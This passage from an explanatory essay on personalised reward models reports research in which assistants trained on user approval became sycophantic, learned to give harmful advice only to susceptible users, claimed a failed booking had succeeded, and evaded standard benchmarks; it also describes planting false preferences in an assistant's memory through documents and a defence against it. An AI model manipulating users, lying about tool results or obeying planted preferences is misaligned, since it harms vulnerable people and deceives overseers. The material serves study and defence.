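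A third experiment in the same paper is closer to reward modelling. The researchers had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small model to score well on them. One set of criteria rewarded responses that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for that. Across 20 values, training on these criteria led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for criteria that favoured the opposite value. The researchers had picked these 20 values as the most likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. The risk is relevant to reward models such as P-GenRM, which turn a person's history into written criteria and could easily turn "likes encouragement" into "don't contradict".

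In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. That fits their theory, in which the same slight tilt does more damage under stronger optimisation. It is also consistent with Meta's finding that the tilt in human data is usually weak, since a developer can make a weak signal matter by weighting it heavily. We can't tell from one incident how much of the problem came from the feedback and how much from the weighting.

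### Harm aimed at a few people

A system trained on user feedback can also learn which users it can please by harmful means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour.

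When all users rated this way, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background details in the conversation, even when those details didn't describe them as gullible. No other policy could earn as much approval, because the two groups rewarded opposite answers.

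In another setting, a booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the training set.

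Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate all the user ratings. They accept that some of this feedback was unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of users rating this way would be enough to produce the behaviour. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. The closest evidence they cite from real people is a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince annotators that wrong answers were right, though it did not involve targeting individuals. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. An individual reward model removes that protection, and Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse in systems with separate parameters for each user.

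Standard tests missed most of this. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The benchmark questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

Average approval can even improve. Suppose training raises approval from 70% to 71% among ordinary users and from 40% to 90% among the susceptible 2%, who now hear what they want. Overall approval rises from 69.4% to 71.4%. About half of that gain comes from the susceptible 2%, but the average makes it look like a modest improvement for everyone. If the assistant gives harmful advice in one in ten of its conversations with susceptible users, that is 0.2% of all conversations. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful advice, and would need to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding any.

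Breaking the results down by person doesn't solve this if approval is still the measure. For a susceptible user, the reward model correctly predicts a thumbs-up and the assistant gets one, so that person's record shows high accuracy and high satisfaction. To detect the harm, someone has to judge the advice by a standard other than whether the user liked it.

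## Which limits protect against manipulation and harmful preferences?

Feedback is even less reliable when it isn't a sincere judgement by the person the assistant serves. If that person has made only ten comparisons, a false one is a tenth of the evidence. Changing one of Mara's eight short choices to a long one would lower her maximum-likelihood estimate from 1.39 to 0.85, and changing three would make her look indifferent. With 1,000 comparisons and the same 80% rate, one change would lower the estimate by only 0.006.

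A planted comparison does more damage on subjects she has never judged. If none of her ten comparisons involved a choice between brands, a single planted one would be the only evidence about that feature, and the feature's weight would be infinite without a penalty on large weights. Pooling data across users doesn't remove the risk, because one ordinary user's ratings can change a shared model's factual claims as well as its style, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis*.

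Misleading feedback may come from Mara herself, from someone else using her account, or from an outsider who plants content that looks like one of her preferences.

### People who answer strategically

Suppose Mara has noticed that the assistant starts replying in one line after she picks short answers a few times. The next time it offers two answers, she picks the longer one even though she prefers the shorter. Her choice misrepresents her preference between those two answers, but it is a reasonable response to an assistant that infers too much from her behaviour.

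*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users. About 60% said they tried to influence what the app would show them later. Some watched videos that didn't interest them to get more of that category, and others avoided videos they liked so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feed.

Their mathematical model shows why this can be rational even if the service and its users have exactly the same goals. In a version of their example, a service shows new users mainstream videos, videos for the majority and videos for a minority. Minority users like 90% of the mainstream and minority videos but none of the majority ones. After a short trial, the service recommends minority videos to anyone who watched at least one of them or watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else. The table shows a minority user's expected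 enjoyment if the period after the trial counts twice as much as the trial.

| | Watches whatever they like | Skips mainstream videos |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment during the trial | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance of getting minority videos afterwards | 81% | 100% |
| Enjoyment afterwards | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| Total | 2.05 | 2.10 |

The user does better by skipping videos they would have enjoyed. Haupt and colleagues also prove that, with two groups of users, this kind of exaggeration can harm other members of the same group. The service overestimates how extreme the group is, so it serves honest members less well. A shared prior learned from exaggerated choices would have the same fault.

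Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this behaviour with a music player and 657 participants in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so only the instructions differed. Participants told that the software gave particular weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it gave weight to listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not.

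Part of the difference could come from the instructions drawing attention to the buttons. But participants told about listening time rated fewer songs than those told nothing about the software, even though the listening-time instructions didn't mention ratings. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described behaving strategically on other services. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the share had a standard deviation of 19 points.

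*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that most users don't behave strategically, partly because they have little ability to plan that far ahead. The music experiment weakens that view but doesn't refute it, since real services rarely tell people which behaviour counts.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, examines how users' strategic behaviour affects a platform. It can help at first, because users who share the platform's interests supply cues that it would otherwise miss. It causes problems when the platform changes its software, because people tailored their choices to the old version. If a developer fixes the one-line replies, Mara's record will still contain long replies that she chose only to prevent short ones.

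Developers could switch to learning from behaviour that seems harder to fake, such as reading time, but users may find out and adapt again. Cen and colleagues recommend removing users' reason to strategise. An assistant could do this by inferring less from each choice, showing Mara what it has inferred and letting her mark a choice as a one-off. Haupt and colleagues suggest an automatic "incognito mode", in which the service promises to ignore certain behaviour, though this works only if users believe the promise.

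### Several people on one account

If Mara and Jonas share an account and use it equally, the short answer is preferred 53% of the time in their combined record. A reward model fitted to that record will predict almost no preference about length, which suits neither of them. A filter for malicious content won't detect the problem, because neither has given false feedback. Ten comparisons are also too few to tell whether the account has two users or one who wants different lengths for different tasks.

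Some participants in the music study already kept several accounts or worried about friends searching on their phones. Separate profiles and a guest mode would solve more of this problem than a better statistical model would.

### Planted preferences

Assistants that keep notes about their users often also read web pages, shared files and the output of other software. Any of these can contain a sentence that looks like a preference. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of a user who has long wanted detailed technical explanations. In week six, a request for short summaries without code appears. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking. An outsider may also have put the request in a document the assistant read.

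Many systems decide whether to believe such a sentence from two clues: how long ago anything last confirmed the old preference, and where the new claim came from. Hossain and colleagues prove that any rule using only these clues faces a trade-off. Against the most skilful imitator,

planted claims accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

The terms on the left are error rates, and δ on the right measures how different planted claims and genuine changes look on the two clues, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If δ is 0.4, a rule that rejects 10% of genuine changes will accept at least 50% of planted claims. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A system can do better by using more of the person's history or by asking them.

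CAPTURE, the system they built, does both. A small language model extracts each claimed preference, along with its source, the situations it covers and how long it should last. A second component compares the claim with the history, allowing for the time between messages. It then either keeps the old belief, replaces it, restricts it to certain situations, adds a new belief, quarantines the claim or asks the user. The researchers set it to ask at most once every twelve interactions.

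Without new supporting evidence, the software's confidence in a belief halves after about 69 days for a lasting preference, 7 days for a preference tied to one project, and 1.4 days for a temporary goal. These figures leave out a learned adjustment. A quarantined claim can't influence any answer, and the software deletes it after about two weeks unless other evidence supports it.

The main test used 480 synthetic conversations containing 132 genuine changes and 192 attempts to plant a preference. The last column shows the success rate when attackers adapted their wording to the defence.

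| Method | Genuine changes followed | Planted claims that succeeded | With adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the newest statement | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested |
| Accept only what comes from the user | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Simpler network with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE had the best balance against ordinary attacks, but the simpler network came close, so much of the gain comes from labelled examples. Against adaptive attackers, CAPTURE was no more secure than the plain source check, but it still followed more genuine changes. Twelve outside testers wrote 240 attacks, and 18.3% succeeded.

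Outside text that the user pastes into the conversation is the hardest case, because the record lists the user as its source and the text may read just like something the user would write. The source check let through 43.6% of the claims in such text. CAPTURE let through 17.5%, or 38.1% with adaptive attackers. For claims that arrived directly from outside, the source check did slightly better, letting through 4.8% against CAPTURE's 7.0%.

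CAPTURE evaluates written statements, which have wording and a stated scope. Comparisons and clicks have neither, so a reward model that learns from them would have less evidence for telling a planted preference from a real one.

### Limiting what each item can do

Since no filter catches everything, a developer can also limit how far any single item moves the estimate. A shared prior already does this to some extent. With the population from the earlier examples (mean 0.5, spread τ = 0.5), changing one of Mara's ten choices moves her most likely weight from 0.78 to 0.62, less than a third of the shift without a prior. If someone changes k choices, the shift can't exceed

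k · D · τ²

where D is the largest difference in the feature between two answers in a changed pair. With D = 1, each changed choice can move the weight by at most 0.25. A pair in which one answer is ten units longer could have ten times the effect, so developers should cap D as well.

This bound still grows with k, which matters if an outsider can supply many items. A stricter rule would cap the total influence of each source or each day, but it would also slow the model's response to real changes in taste. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, Mara's estimate needed seven comparisons to catch up after her taste reversed, which would take a week if each day counted as one comparison. An instruction that she gives in the settings should therefore take effect immediately.

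Recording the source of every item is also worthwhile. Without source information, CAPTURE let through 14 percentage points more planted claims. But with a strict source check, the assistant would ignore Mara's style guide if she keeps it in a shared file.

A profile that people can read and edit helps with all three kinds of misleading feedback. Mara can write "short at work, full explanations when I'm studying" instead of choosing answers strategically. She can remove Jonas's preferences from a shared account, or delete an entry she doesn't recognise. In CAPTURE's reference version, users can see, revise and delete every stored belief, and the software doesn't save guesses about protected characteristics.

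This is harder to offer with a numerical reward model. Nobody can usefully edit 4,096 weights, and even six user weights may belong to base functions with no clear meaning. A written summary is easier to read, but it may leave out what influences the answers. CAPTURE tests each memory it cites by generating the answer again without it, and drops the memory from its explanation if the answer stays the same. This takes extra computation for every reply. Deleting an entry also doesn't undo its effect on a shared prior already trained on it.

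People may not notice a false entry. Hossain and colleagues had 40 people use an assistant for two to three weeks and label the preferences it extracted. They planted false claims only afterwards, so the study doesn't show how many the participants would have spotted.

### What should an assistant not learn from one person?

None of these checks would have protected the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Their approval was sincere and came from their own accounts, and an editable profile would have described them correctly. Protecting these users means deciding that an assistant should not learn certain preferences, however strong the evidence for those preferences.

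One option is to cap how far an assistant can move from the shared model. The table shows how common each of three behaviours could become if the KL divergence were capped at 0.15 per response and the assistant used all of it to increase that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share under the shared model | Largest share under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50% | 77% |
| Answers laid out as tables | 0.1% | 5% |
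| Harmful advice | 0.1% | 5% |

Someone who wanted tables half the time would need a cap of about 2.8, which would also allow harmful advice half the time. A cap is useful against unforeseen errors but is a poor way to rule out a particular harm.

Another option is to learn style but not facts. The assistant would use the shared reward for accuracy and safety, and add personal weights only for qualities such as length and tone:

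personal reward = shared reward + Σ (user weight · style score)

An assistant has to separate facts about the person from facts about the world. It should learn from someone's feedback that they are vegan or already know statistics, but not that a formula they misremember is correct.

A strong style preference can still outweigh substance. Suppose the shared reward gives one point for a warning about mixing two medicines, and the warning makes the answer half a unit longer. If Mara's model has a weight of 0.75 for short answers, it subtracts 0.38 for the extra length, and the answer with the warning still scores higher. At a weight of 3, it subtracts 1.5, and the answer without the warning wins. Learning a supportive tone can also encourage sycophancy. Developers can reduce both risks by first checking answers for accuracy and necessary warnings, then using personal style only to choose among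 those that pass.

Fixed safety rules apply the same idea to harm. CAPTURE generates eight answers and picks the one with the highest

personal score − 2 · risk, provided that risk ≤ 0.35

Suppose one answer has a personal score of 3 and a risk of 0.5, and another has a score of 1 and a risk of 0.1. The first scores higher under the formula alone, 2.0 to 0.8, but its risk exceeds the limit, so it is excluded. The user's profile cannot change the limit. A separate classifier estimates the risk because training on individual preferences can lower a reward model's own safety scores.

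When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded three times as often. The system also followed 4 percentage points more of the genuine changes in preference, so the limit blocks some of those too. How well the limit works depends on the accuracy of the classifier. With the limit in place, 8.0% of the harmful attempts still succeeded, and the system refused 9.0% of harmless test requests, compared with 8.2% for an assistant without personalisation.

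### Who sets the limits?

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of control, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one.

| Who decides | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | What no assistant may produce | Incitement to genocide |
| Companies and developer communities | Further limits on lawful content | Whether an assistant may adopt far-left or far-right values |
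| The user | Everything that remains | Reading level, style and what the assistant remembers |

An earlier version of the paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), adds requirements to these restrictions. For example, a company could let people choose a sarcastic assistant but still require it to present several views on a contested question. This version also suggests refusing most requests that break the top tier's rules and responding to many of the rest with warnings or offers of support.

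In a reward model, a person's feedback should therefore affect only the weights in the user's tier. The 2023 version acknowledges that the scheme doesn't settle what belongs in each tier, and that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model without the company's limits.

### When limits override legitimate preferences

The main objection to such limits is that they let a majority or a company decide which tastes are acceptable. Kirk and colleagues themselves criticise current practice for relying on feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, under guidelines written by a few developers. A nurse may want doses without repeated warnings, a writer may want brutal criticism, and a believer may want answers that take a religious view for granted. Shrinkage already underestimates unusual tastes like Jonas's, and a cap on distance from the shared model would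 restrict the same people again. Relying on the law doesn't solve this, because some governments ban criticism of themselves.

Part of the answer is to define limits by the harm they prevent, not by how unusual a preference is. This favours a short list of fixed rules over a tight cap on distance, which would also restrict harmless preferences such as Jonas's for long answers. Kirk and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others. Under that principle, the case against an assistant that incites violence is strong, but the case against one that encourages its own user to take drugs is weaker.

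Someone who accepts Mill's principle can still support a limit in the second case, because the limit applies to the assistant. The user remains free to take drugs and to ask about their effects, while the company declines to train a system that gets better at encouraging drug use. This argument is less convincing when the limit withholds information that the person needs and can't easily find elsewhere.

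Developers can also let an assistant infer harmless preferences from behaviour but require a deliberate request for risky ones. For example, it would be reckless to infer from ten clicks that a nurse wants no warnings about doses, but she could turn them off herself after reading about the consequences. A deliberate request doesn't prove that the choice is free or well informed, so a few rules should still have no override.

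Without the limits, a system that maximises approval can also change people's preferences, as in the example of Mara's finished answers. But this doesn't show that a company's judgement is better than the user's. If a limit blocks an answer, the assistant should tell the person which rule applied and offer a way to challenge it. Otherwise, when a rule is mistaken, the person may think the assistant just hasn't learned their taste.

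Competition offers another partial answer, because companies can set different limits and people can choose between them. That helps only if the companies' rules differ and switching is easy. People with unusual tastes have the most to lose by switching, since a new assistant would start again from average preferences unless users could take their profiles with them.
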